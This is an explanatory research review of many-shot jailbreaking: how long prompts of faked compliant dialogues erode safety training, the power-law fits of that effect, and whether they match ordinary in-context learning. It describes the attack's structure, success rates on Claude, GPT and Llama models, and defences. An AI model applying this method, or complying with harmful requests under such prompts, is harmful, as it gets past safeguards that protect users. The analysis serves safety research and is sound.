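# The power-law scaling shared by many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning

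## Many-shot jailbreaking, in-context learning and how to read a power law

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour that comes from examples in its prompt (the text a user gives it), while the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives a classic example, in which a prompt that pairs English words with their French translations leads the model to translate the next English word. If the list runs "cheese, fromage; bread, pain; milk", the model continues with "lait" without being told to translate. Each worked example is called a demonstration, or shot. The effect first showed up in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and it extends to summarising, arithmetic and many tasks that users make up on the spot.

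Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is any input that gets past this training. In many-shot jailbreaking, the prompt opens with a long invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and it closes with the question the attacker wants answered. A handful of these exchanges usually has no effect, but many models answer after a few hundred. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) described the attack in work led from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Others had already tried it with a few examples, and the new work used much longer prompts. At the start of 2023 a model could take in about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a long essay, and a year later some could take in a million.

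Safety training, then, can suppress a behaviour without erasing it. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) trained a model out of a behaviour and then used demonstrations to try to bring it back. The attack still works on some models. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) put up to 128 demonstrations before harmful requests. Compliance rose with the share of harmful demonstrations in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B mostly kept refusing.

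In the 2024 work, the researchers also found that as demonstrations accumulate, the harmful answer becomes more likely according to a power law, and that improvement on harmless tasks also follows a power law. Anthropic's post for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), suggests that the attack is a special case of in-context learning. How much the resemblance supports that suggestion depends first on what the researchers plotted.

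### Success rate and negative log-likelihood

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Researchers measure it by having a judge, usually another language model, sort the model's replies. The criteria vary. Dai and Patel count every reply that is not a refusal as compliance. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, use a scorer that also rates how specific and relevant the reply is, so a vague non-refusal scores low.

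Negative log-likelihood (NLL) can be computed without a judge. The researcher picks a particular harmful answer in advance and reads off the probability P that the model gives it after the demonstrations and the final question. The NLL is minus the natural logarithm of P, so a lower NLL means a more likely answer. It is 0 for a certain answer, 0.69 for an even chance, and 6.9 for one chance in a thousand. Anil and colleagues average the NLL over many draws of demonstrations and questions.

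The two measures are easiest to compare when the answer is a single word. Suppose the test asks whether the assistant agrees with some callous statement, and safety training discourages the answer "yes". The success rate is then P, which equals e^(-NLL). If the NLL halves repeatedly, from 8 to 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the chance of a "yes" rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14%, 37%, 61% and 78%. The NLL falls by the same factor at every step, while the success rate follows an S-shaped curve, barely moving at first, then climbing steeply, then slowing as it nears 100%.

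Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this S shape when they gave Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about personality. The change was slow at first, then fast, with the midpoint of the fast stretch typically near 50%, and then it leveled off. The success rate alone can't establish that the first few demonstrations do nothing until some threshold is reached. For questions about deception, Anil and colleagues recorded harmful replies from Claude 2.0 at 0.39% with one, two and four demonstrations. A success rate that low is too coarse to show whether anything is changing, but the NLL can show it, which is why they fitted their power law to the NLL.

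With long answers the conversion between the two measures breaks down. Anil and colleagues add up the NLL over every token of the answer, and for paragraph-length answers to harmful questions the totals run into the hundreds. An NLL of 400 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10^174. Yet with 64 demonstrations Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies to between 14% and 37% of such questions, depending on the topic. There is no contradiction here. A model can comply in countless different wordings, and the NLL concerns one of them. The rules of probability split it into two parts:

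NLL of the answer = -log P(the model complies) - log P(this wording, given that it complies)

Demonstrations could lower either part of the NLL. The model might become more willing to answer, or it might only pick up the length and style of the answers in the prompt, which would make the researcher's chosen wording more likely. A falling NLL on long answers therefore does not by itself show that the model is becoming more willing. Tests with one-word answers avoid this problem almost entirely because they leave little room for style.

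A smaller difference is that Ackerman and Panickssery report the average NLL per token instead of the total. They estimate that jailbreaks begin at a per-token NLL of around 1.0 on one of their datasets. For answers of a fixed length, averaging divides the whole curve by a constant, which changes its height but not its slope on logarithmic axes, so heights from the two papers are not comparable.

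### Reading the formula

The formula that Anil and colleagues fit is

NLL = C n^(-alpha) + K

where n is the number of demonstrations and C, alpha and K are constants that the researcher estimates from the data. Take C = 8, alpha = 0.5 and K = 0. Raising n to the power -0.5 means dividing by its square root, so the NLL is 8 at one demonstration, 8/2 = 4 at four, 8/4 = 2 at sixteen and 8/8 = 1 at sixty-four. These are the numbers from the one-word example above. Every further halving costs four times as many demonstrations as the one before, which is the characteristic economy of a power law: progress never stops, and it gets steadily more expensive.

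Taking logarithms of both sides, with K = 0, gives

log NLL = log C - alpha log n

This is the equation of a straight line. On log-log axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the four points (1, 8), (4, 4), (16, 2) and (64, 1) lie on a line with a slope of -0.5. The exponent alpha is how steeply the line falls, and researchers often call it the slope. The intercept is the line's height at the left edge, where n = 1 and the NLL equals C. The formula gives no finite value for a prompt with no demonstrations, because n^(-alpha) grows without limit as n approaches zero. Anil and colleagues still treat the intercept as a measure of how likely the behaviour is without any examples, which is reasonable as a rough guide.

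The table changes one constant at a time.

| Demonstrations (n) | C = 8, alpha = 0.5, K = 0 | K raised to 1 | C raised to 16 | alpha cut to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 16 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 64 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

A positive K bends the line on log-log axes. With K = 1, the NLL starts at 9, close to where it was before, but the curve flattens as it approaches 1 and can never fall below it. In a one-word test, this limits the success rate to e^(-1), or 37%, however many demonstrations are given. *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?* (Xhonneux, 2024) reported a similar plateau in Llama models. Demonstrations raised the probability of a harmful output only up to a point, and the models stayed safe even with a very large number of examples. A positive K is harder to interpret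 in tests with long answers, because even a model that always complied would spread its probability over many wordings, and this alone would keep the NLL of any one of them above zero.

Changing C slides the whole line up or down and keeps it parallel to the original. Changing alpha tilts it. The difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to defend a model. With K = 0, the number of demonstrations needed to bring the NLL down to some target t is

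n = (C / t)^(1/alpha)

For t = 1 the original line needs 64. Doubling C pushes this to 256, which is a nuisance for the attacker and no more than that if the context window has room. Halving alpha pushes it to 4,096. An alpha of zero would make the line flat, and no amount of text would help. For this reason Anil and colleagues regard a defence that only raises the intercept as a delay. (One figure caption in their paper has safety training lowering the intercept. The main text has it rising, and it must rise on these axes if the harmful answer becomes less likely.)

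### Task learning and persona inference

Suppose a prompt shows an assistant answering a hundred ordinary questions, on topics such as cooking or opera, and insulting the person who asked in every answer. If the next question is about buying a guitar, the model will probably produce another insult, and there are two natural explanations for this.

One explanation is task learning, in which the model has worked out how inputs map to outputs. Here it maps questions to insults, just as it maps sentences to their French translations. The other is persona inference, in which the model has worked out what kind of speaker is answering. Somebody who insults a hundred strangers in a row is hostile, and will insult the next one too. Both explanations also apply to harmful requests, where the model may have learned the rule "answer the question in full" or may have concluded that this assistant does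 not care about the rules.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, use "task learning" more narrowly, to mean picking up a new mapping from the demonstrations themselves. When a model only identifies a task it already knows, they call it task recognition. They separated the two by changing the labels in classification tasks. With random labels, a model can only recognize the task, and performance stayed largely flat as demonstrations increased. With arbitrary symbols in place of the usual labels, a model has to learn the mapping afresh, and the larger models kept improving. Chat models already know how to answer questions, so if many-shot jailbreaking is a matter of tasks, much of it may be task recognition. The broad sense of task learning, working out the mapping by any means, includes both.

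In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) start from the fact that a language model first learns to predict all kinds of text, and that predicting what people write requires some model of the writers. A persona is one of these simulated characters. On their account, later training refines one persona in particular, the helpful Assistant, and what the Assistant does is evidence about who it is. Ackerman and Panickssery describe the jailbreak similarly, as many examples of an "assistant" persona misbehaving. Some researchers formalize this idea of evidence as Bayesian updating, in which each demonstration shifts the odds between rival hypotheses about the speaker.

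The two explanations make the same prediction for the guitar question but differ on what else should change. A hostile speaker would presumably be unpleasant in other ways and settings too, whereas a rule about answering questions with insults gives no particular reason to expect that.

### From a shared curve to a shared mechanism

Anil and colleagues hypothesized that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning rest on similar mechanisms. They tested this on harmless tasks, found power laws there as well, and took the result as some evidence for the hypothesis. They also worried that if the same circuits are responsible for both, it may be hard to block the attack without damaging a useful ability.

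How strongly a shared curve suggests a shared mechanism depends on how often unrelated mechanisms would produce the same curve. If power laws in n were rare, finding two of them would suggest a common cause. But if most processes that learn from examples yield something close to a power law, we should expect the match whatever the model is doing, and persona inference could produce it as easily as task learning. Sharing a formula is also a much weaker resemblance than sharing an exponent, since two curves can both be straight lines on log-log axes and still have different slopes.

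The NLL measures the network's outputs, but researchers can also look for shared mechanisms inside the network. An attention head is a component that, at each position in the text, picks out earlier positions and carries information forward from them. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at a given layer for a given token. A direction in activation space is a fixed way of changing those numbers that corresponds to a property of the text or the reply, such as whether a request looks harmful. Researchers often find a direction by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other.

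Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, kept a harmful request fixed and tracked its activation as they increased the number of harmful demonstrations before it from 1 to 16. In two open models, the activation moved step by step from the region typical of harmful requests into the region typical of harmless ones. This drift would be equally consistent with a model learning a task or changing its estimate of who was speaking.

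## What was measured with harmful and with benign demonstrations

The claim that learning from harmful and from benign demonstrations follows the same kind of curve comes from one set of experiments, but the harmful and benign experiments differed in more than the content of the demonstrations. For the harmful ones, Anil and colleagues got most of their material from a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. They shuffled the question-and-answer pairs and sent them to the target model as one long dialogue in a single prompt.

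### Three harmful test sets and five models

The largest test set, the malicious use cases, holds about 10,000 requests that would break the usage policies of the big AI companies. The results cover four topics: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. A typical answer is a paragraph long. Anil and colleagues used Claude 2.0, prompted with about a dozen labelled examples, to separate refusals from harmful answers. Its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 replies.

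The runs with one-word answers used published yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits. Most of these runs concern psychopathy, and others cover narcissism, Machiavellianism, acquiring resources and the view that the ends justify the means. The insult set instead pairs bad answers with 568 harmless questions that people wrote for ordinary assistant training.

On the malicious requests, Claude 2.0 refused almost everything after a short prompt and often complied after a long one.

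| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The longest of these prompts was nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate was still rising at that length. Every rate is a multiple of 1/256, so the rates for eight demonstrations probably represent one, three, two and zero harmful replies.

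The other two sets needed fewer demonstrations. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 demonstrations and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the personality questions, it gave the malign answer almost every time when the prompt contained more than 128 demonstrations.

Only the psychopathy questions were tested on all five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. Google's models were left out because Google did not let users see the probabilities. Around 128 demonstrations were enough for all five models to adopt the behaviour. The NLL of the psychopathic answer became a straight line on log-log axes "with enough shots", in the paper's words, so the power law describes the later part of these curves and may not fit the first few demonstrations.

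A separate part of the team then repeated the attack on Claude 2.0, using its own code and the public benchmark HarmBench. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 31% of the benchmark's 200 standard requests, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack that the benchmark's makers had tried on that model. This is good evidence that the attack works outside the original test sets. It is not evidence for or against the power law, because the team measured success rates there rather than NLL.

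### From single answers to a curve

Anil and colleagues used an efficient method to collect the NLLs for the curves. Suppose they shuffle 2,000 question-and-answer pairs into a list and take the first 128 as one prompt. A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so one pass through this prompt gives the NLL of every answer in it. The tenth answer has nine demonstrations before it, and the hundredth has ninety-nine. They then move the start of the prompt down the list by one pair, run the 128 pairs from there, and so on. Each point on the curve is the average NLL at one position across all these prompts.

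With this method, the averages for 50 and 51 demonstrations, for example, cover almost exactly the same answers. Some answers are much harder to predict than others, but this difference largely cancels when both averages include the same answers. Anil and colleagues accept a little bias in exchange for less scatter.

But neighbouring points then share most of their data, so a smooth line is weak evidence that each point is precise. The plots have no error bars. Anil and colleagues argue that the same trend on many datasets is worth more than one dataset measured very precisely. That seems right for testing whether a trend exists, but seeing the trend on many datasets is less help in testing whether two exponents differ.

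Adding demonstrations also makes a prompt longer, and none of these plots separates the effect of length from the effect of the number of demonstrations. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, varied the style, density, topic and format of demonstrations in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, and concluded that length was the main factor in whether an attack worked. Repeated demonstrations and even random filler text could get past safety training. Some of the increase in the table above may therefore come from length alone. Length is a much less plausible explanation for the results on the personality questions, because random text doesn't indicate that the psychopathic answer is the one to give.

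### The benign tests

For the benign demonstrations, Anil and colleagues used six question-answering datasets unrelated to safety. LogiQA tests logical reasoning about a passage, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception. Winogrande tests whether the reader can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, while CommonsenseQA and CREAK test everyday knowledge. They measured the NLL of each dataset's own answers, which fell as the number of demonstrations grew, and the curves looked like power laws on log-log axes. Anil and colleagues add that earlier work had found a similar pattern in ordinary text, where a model's average error falls as a power law in the number of tokens it has already read.

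Anil and colleagues measured the harmful curves on chat models such as Claude 2.0, which their developers had trained to refuse, and the benign curves on the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, before any of that training. The difference is easy to miss because they name Claude 2.0 as the model in both plots in their post for general readers and mention the base model only in an appendix to the paper.

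The comparison therefore changes both the model and the kind of demonstration. Training has made harmful answers from Claude 2.0 unlikely, and the demonstrations work against that training. Nothing comparable makes the right answer to a trivia question less likely in a base model. The power law appears despite this difference, which arguably makes the match more impressive. However, the two plots don't isolate the effect of harmfulness, because that would require showing the same model both kinds of demonstration.

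Trivia demonstrations can teach a base model that a question will be followed by a short, correct answer in a certain format. They don't help with the answers themselves, since knowing who painted one picture does not help anyone name the composer of an opera. A base model has to learn the question-and-answer pattern from the prompt because it has not been trained to answer questions. Claude 2.0 is a chat model and does not need to learn this pattern, so it must be learning at least partly something else from harmful demonstrations.

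### What "the same power law" means

In their post, Anil and colleagues write that benign learning follows "the same kind of power law" as the jailbreak. The curves share a formula, but each has its own C, alpha and K, and nobody found that the exponents were equal. The paper has no table of fitted exponents, so any values for them have to come from its plots.

On the plot for malicious requests, the vertical axis runs from about 400 to about 560 and the horizontal axis from 1 to 64 demonstrations. Even a curve that crossed the whole plot from corner to corner would fall by only 29%. With K = 0, its exponent would be

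alpha = log(560/400) / log(64) = 0.08

The plot for the personality questions runs from 10 down to 0.001 and covers roughly 2 to 128 demonstrations, again a factor of 64. A curve that fell a hundredfold over that range would have an exponent of 1.1, and one that fell a thousandfold would have an exponent of 1.7. These are rough readings from the axes, not fitted values, but one harmful test has an exponent more than ten times that of another on the same model, which is too wide a gap for reading error to explain.

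This limits what we can learn from comparing exponents across the harmful and benign plots, since there is no typical harmful exponent to set beside a typical benign one.

Most of the gap probably comes from the length of the answers, since the NLL of a paragraph depends on its wording as well as on how likely the model is to comply. Claude 2.0 complied with 0.39% of deception requests after one demonstration and 36.7% after 64, so the negative logarithm of the compliance rate fell by 4.5, from 5.5 to 1.0. The NLL of the full answers is around 500 and appears to fall by tens of units. If so, the malicious-request curves mostly track the model getting better at predicting the wording of the answers, and only a small part of the fall comes from the model becoming more likely to comply.

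This calculation is rough. The model could be far more reluctant on many requests than the average success rate suggests, and on those the willingness part would fall by more than 4.5. Still, only extreme reluctance on most requests would make up the difference.

Anil and colleagues point out that the four malicious topics have much the same exponent, although hate speech and drug sales have little in common. The tested model could be learning something general, such as a willingness to comply. The exponents could also be similar because a single helpful-only model wrote the answers on all four topics, at about the same length and in the same style, so the tested model had the same amount of style to pick up in each.

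### Changing the prompt format

Anil and colleagues tested three changes to the speaker labels on the insult set. They swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". The line moved up or down considerably but kept almost the same slope. Safety training had a similar effect in their experiments, shifting the intercept but not the slope.

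Surprisingly, the unfamiliar labels seemed to make the attack more effective. Anil and colleagues suggest that safety training used the standard labels and carries over less well to others. If this is right, the intercept depends on how strongly a prompt triggers the model's safety training, while the slope depends on something that the labels barely affect.

Ackerman and Panickssery later got a more mixed result with Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced the standard labels with randomly chosen ones, as an attacker would have to do if the model's host stripped the real labels from incoming text. On three sets of harmful questions, the slope became significantly flatter and the attack largely stopped working. The original finding held up only on insults, which they took from the 2024 work. The slope there was -0.013 on their axes with either kind of label.

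Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that an 8-billion-parameter model has trouble working out what the strange labels mean. That would explain the result for harmful questions, but not why insults were different. Perhaps the model can recognise an insult whoever is speaking, but needs to know which lines are the assistant's to tell that the assistant has been complying.

### Changing the size of the model

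When Anil and colleagues attacked models from the Claude 2.0 family with different numbers of parameters, the larger models needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given success rate, and their exponents were larger. In their post, they connect this with larger models' tendency to be better at in-context learning in general. The result is what we would expect if the jailbreak is a form of in-context learning.

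An appendix to the paper complicates this. There Anil and colleagues fit a single formula to the number of demonstrations n and the number of parameters N together. In simplified notation it is

NLL = A (1 + n/n0)^(-a) + B (1 + N/N0)^(-b)

where everything except n and N is a constant to estimate from the data. The 1 inside each bracket keeps the formula finite when there are no demonstrations. Size appears only in the second term, which does the job that K does in the simpler formula. On this account a larger model has a lower floor, but its exponent a is the same as a small model's, and each extra demonstration lowers the NLL by the same amount in both.

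The formula fitted well on two benign datasets, TruthfulQA and GSM8K (a set of mathematical word problems), for models with up to 52 billion parameters. It did not fit the psychopathy questions. Taken at face value, these results mean that larger models learn faster than smaller ones from harmful demonstrations but at the same speed from benign ones, even though both kinds of learning follow the same family of curves.

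One reason to be careful with that conclusion is that a lower floor can look like a larger exponent. Suppose demonstrations contribute 4 n^(-0.5) to the NLL of every model, and the floor is 2 for a small model and 0.5 for a large one.

| | NLL at 1 demonstration | NLL at 64 | Fall | Apparent exponent if K = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.21 |
| Large model | 4.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.36 |

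Both models have a true exponent of 0.5, so they learn equally fast. Yet the large model's curve is clearly steeper on log-log axes, and a straight line drawn through it would suggest that large models learn faster. Anil and colleagues' formula includes the floor, K, but a fit over a limited range can easily offset a small error in K with a small error in alpha. The joint formula's failure on the psychopathy questions suggests that a changing floor doesn't fully explain those results, but it doesn't establish how much the exponent changes.

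The experiments also use different models and answer lengths. The joint formula comes from an older line of models than Claude 2.0. The psychopathy questions have one-word answers, while the benign datasets have longer ones, with NLLs of roughly 8 to 18 for TruthfulQA and 60 to 140 for GSM8K. Answer length has a large effect on the shape of these curves, as seen with the malicious requests, so it could also explain this difference. A harmless yes-or-no test across the same range of sizes would help determine whether it does.

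### Later replications

Two other groups have reproduced the harmful curve on Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model that anyone can download. Ackerman and Panickssery used harmful questions and insults, with up to 48 demonstrations in a window of 8,192 tokens. They averaged over 100 target questions and gave confidence intervals for their slopes, which the original paper did not. The NLL again fell along a power law.

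The success rates ranked in the same order as for Claude 2.0. After 4 demonstrations, Llama insulted the user in 42% of cases and gave an inappropriate answer to no more than 7% of harmful questions. With the longest prompts, the rate of insults rose to about 96% and the rate of inappropriate answers to between 21% and 46%, depending on the dataset.

Bigelow and colleagues used yes-or-no personality questions, with up to 128 demonstrations. The persona's answer is "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half, so a model can't score well simply by repeating "yes". Llama still scored close to 100%. They also tested two other small chat models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

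The work of Bigelow and colleagues supports the 2024 data more directly than it supports the formula. They model the probability of the matching answer as an S-shaped curve, and their power law describes how fast evidence builds up inside that curve. A good fit to their formula is therefore not a second confirmation that the NLL itself follows C n^(-alpha) + K.

### The attack on current models

There is less evidence about the leading commercial models. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes the models' testing and risks, Anthropic reported results from a test taken from the 2024 work. After many-shot prompts, Opus 4 acted on about 25% of requests for harmful advice, almost exactly the same rate as the older Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. A single success rate isn't enough to tell whether the underlying curve changed, because a higher intercept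 and a steeper slope could cancel out at one prompt length.

Developers' statements from 2026 are more encouraging but less specific. OpenAI wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. Both statements are about jailbreaks in general, of which many-shot prompts are only one kind.

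Fable 5.1 also runs with classifiers, separate programs that can block a request or a reply regardless of what the model would have done. They can defeat an attack without changing how the model learns from its prompt. Similarly, in 2024, Anil and colleagues placed a short warning before and after prompts with 205 demonstrations, which reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% without changing the model's weights.

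Open models have no such layer unless the user adds one, so results from them show more clearly how the model itself behaves. Dai and Patel, for example, found in 2026 that most of their open models were still susceptible.

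## The view that both curves come from the same task-learning machinery

Anil and colleagues argue from the curves to a shared mechanism in four steps:

1. As harmful demonstrations accumulate, the NLL of a harmful answer falls along a power law.
2. As benign demonstrations accumulate, the NLL of the right answer on an unrelated task also falls along a power law.
3. If two processes follow the same regularity, they probably have the same cause.
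4. So many-shot jailbreaking probably works through the mechanisms behind ordinary in-context learning.

The first two steps are measurements. Anil and colleagues never state the third step, but the conclusion requires it. Their worry that a defence could damage useful learning depends on this conclusion.

Anil and colleagues write cautiously that the benign curves provide "some evidence" that the mechanisms are related. Their post for general readers is firmer, calling the attack a special case of in-context learning. That is true by definition, whatever the curves look like, but it leaves open whether the same parts of the network are responsible for both. Schaeffer, a co-author, also makes a firmer claim on his website, where he writes that learning from demonstrations often follows the same power law whether or not they are harmful. An anonymous teaching page on the attack goes furthest,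 calling the two shapes identical and the mechanism the same. This overstates the data, because the curves share a formula but have different exponents.

Chen and colleagues put forward the most ambitious version of this view. They wrote in 2026 that the mechanism of the attack "remains unexplained" and proposed that it amounts to temporary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each of which makes the answer in some training example more likely. Chen and colleagues argue that reading a demonstration shifts the model's activations in about the same direction as one such step would. Their derivation does not depend on the demonstrations being harmful, so if it is right, harmful and benign demonstrations go through the same process.

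However, the algebra has a problem. Chen and colleagues sum the steps from all N examples for real fine-tuning, but average them for the in-context version. Unlike a sum, an average of similar steps stays about the same size as examples accumulate. Taken literally, the in-context formula therefore doesn't predict that activations drift further with every demonstration, which is the observation it was meant to explain. Chen and colleagues also don't derive a curve for the NLL, so the theory can't yet account for the power law.

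### Power laws far from jailbreaking

The best support for a common cause is how widely the pattern holds. Together, the harmful and benign curves cover several models, a wide range of questions and different speaker labels, so anyone who thinks the match is a coincidence has to explain many cases.

The list also includes text without demonstrations. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues noticed that a model predicts later tokens in a passage better than earlier ones, and that its loss (the average NLL per token) falls roughly as a power law in the token's position. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, extended this to 32,768 tokens with versions of Llama 2 that they trained further on long texts. They fitted the same formula that Anil and colleagues later used, with the number of tokens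 in place of the number of demonstrations. In their largest model (70 billion parameters), each doubling of the context cut the part of the loss above the floor by about 30%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.51. Larger models had larger exponents, as Anil and colleagues later found for the jailbreak.

Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the power law might come from the models' architecture and training, or from language itself, where correlations between words fade as a power law with distance. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) develops the second idea. As a reader sees more of the preceding text, uncertainty about the next word falls towards a limit, and the remaining gap shrinks as a power of n, the number of words read. On this account, even a perfect predictor would show a power law, and the curve that Xiong and colleagues fitted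 would at least partly reflect the statistics of text.

That explanation doesn't easily apply to many-shot prompts. Anil and colleagues shuffled their demonstrations, so the hundredth is no more closely related to the final question than the first. The model's gains from a longer prompt must come from something the demonstrations have in common.

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, used data further removed from language. They gave the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 long lists of numbers and compared its predictions for the next number with the true probabilities. Some lists came from chaotic equations. Others came from systems that jump at random between four states, with jump probabilities also chosen at random, so the model couldn't have memorized them. In most systems, the error fell as a power law in the length of the list.

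The exceptions were two kinds of random walk, where improvement stopped after about 100 steps. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the walks continually reaching new values. The power law may therefore require new examples to resemble old ones, as shuffled demonstrations do.

The result is evidence for a general ability to learn from context, but that ability may need only simple computation. Liu and colleagues ran simple programs on the same data, and one that just counts how often each state follows another had error curves much like those of Llama 2.

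### A model of averaging

A common cause would be more convincing with an account of how it produces the curve. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues analyse a toy version of a transformer, the type of network that all these language models use. It has three stages:

1. Early layers gather the information in each demonstration onto its last token.
2. In a middle layer, one attention head attends equally to all of these last tokens and passes on the average of what it finds there.
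3. The remaining layers answer the final question using this average. Nothing else about the demonstrations reaches them.

In their example, a prompt pairs a banana with yellow, grass with green and blood with red, then asks about the sky. Each pair contributes a vector (a list of numbers) that roughly encodes the instruction "name the colour", and the head averages these vectors.

Let v_i be the vector that the head would pass on if it attended only to demonstration i. With n demonstrations, its output is

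h = (v_1 + v_2 + ... + v_n) / n

The argument is easier to follow if each v_i is a single number, drawn independently from a distribution with mean m and variance s^2. The v_i from any one demonstration differs from m, and averaging cancels part of the error. The sum of n such numbers has variance n s^2. Dividing the sum by n to get h divides the variance by n^2, so h has variance s^2/n. With four times as many demonstrations, h is typically half as far from m.

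Now let f(h) be the probability that the later layers comply when the head's output is h. Close to m, a smooth function is nearly equal to an expression built from its value, slope and curvature at that point (a second-order Taylor expansion):

f(h) ≈ f(m) + f'(m) (h - m) + (1/2) f''(m) (h - m)^2

The last step is to average over many random prompts. The average of h - m is zero, which removes the slope term. The average of (h - m)^2 is the variance, s^2/n. This leaves

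average success = f(m) + f''(m) s^2 / (2n)

plus terms that shrink faster. (The paper omits the factor of 1/2, which affects only the constant.) The success rate approaches f(m), and the remaining distance is proportional to 1/n. If f(m) is 90% and f''(m) s^2 is -0.4, the success rate is 85% with four demonstrations, 88.75% with sixteen and 89.7% with sixty-four. The same steps work for -log f in place of f, so the NLL also approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1.

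In this example, more demonstrations help because f curves downward at m. An average that falls below m therefore lowers the success rate more than an average equally far above m raises it, so reducing the errors raises the success rate. If f curved upward at m, more demonstrations would make the attack less successful, and the derivation doesn't rule this out.

A more serious difficulty is that the average value of h is m from the first demonstration onwards. The equation describes a model that, on average, gets the right message from one example, with further examples only reducing the variation around that average. Claude 2.0 went from refusing almost every deception request to answering most of them, which looks much more like a change in the message itself.

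### Attention to the start of the prompt

Anil and colleagues give a second source of the 1/n term, and it handles this difficulty better. Prompts begin with a special start token. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1 and can't be exactly zero, so the start token always gets some of the attention. Suppose it gets r times as much as a single demonstration. If we ignore the random errors from before, the head's output is

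h = (r v_start + n m) / (r + n)

and its distance from m is

h - m = (v_start - m) r / (r + n)

With few demonstrations, the output is mostly v_start, the start token's own vector, which contains no information about the demonstrations. As n grows, the output moves towards m. If r is 100, one demonstration gets 1% of the weight, a hundred together get 50% and a thousand together get 91%.

Once n is much larger than r, the distance is nearly proportional to 1/n. All prompts of a given length now miss m in the same direction, so the slope term no longer averages out, and the success rate again approaches its limit with an exponent of 1.

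The fraction r/(r + n) equals (1 + n/r)^(-1), which has the same form as the first term of the joint formula for demonstrations and model size, with r in place of n0 and an exponent of 1. Anil and colleagues found that a formula of this type described the psychopathy curves well even for small n, although they fitted the exponent to the data.

### Testing the toy model

Anil and colleagues left the testing of both ideas to future work. Later studies of ordinary tasks support the averaging step, at least roughly.

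In *From Compression to Expansion*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave models simple tasks, such as naming the next letter of the alphabet, and compared the activations that different sets of demonstrations produced for the same task. The activations clustered more tightly with more demonstrations. In their mathematical analysis, the variance shrinks as 1/n and the mean moves from its zero-demonstration value towards a limit, which corresponds to both parts of the toy model.

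In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the sum more directly. They blocked a small model, Gemma-2-2B, from attending to more than one demonstration at a time and recorded the vector that each one produced. A weighted sum of these vectors accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation in the whole prompt's vector on average. Inserting the sum into a prompt without demonstrations recovered most of the effect of the whole prompt's vector. They used three to ten demonstrations, with a preliminary check at twenty, so the result may not hold for hundreds.

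However, the heads did not weight the demonstrations equally. They gave more attention to recent demonstrations and less to those that fitted more than one task. The demonstrations also influenced one another. The 1/n law still holds when the weights are mildly unequal, as they were on ordinary tasks, but strongly unequal weights would break it. For example, if the weight halved with each step back from the question, the average would never be steadier than an equal average of three demonstrations, however long the prompt.

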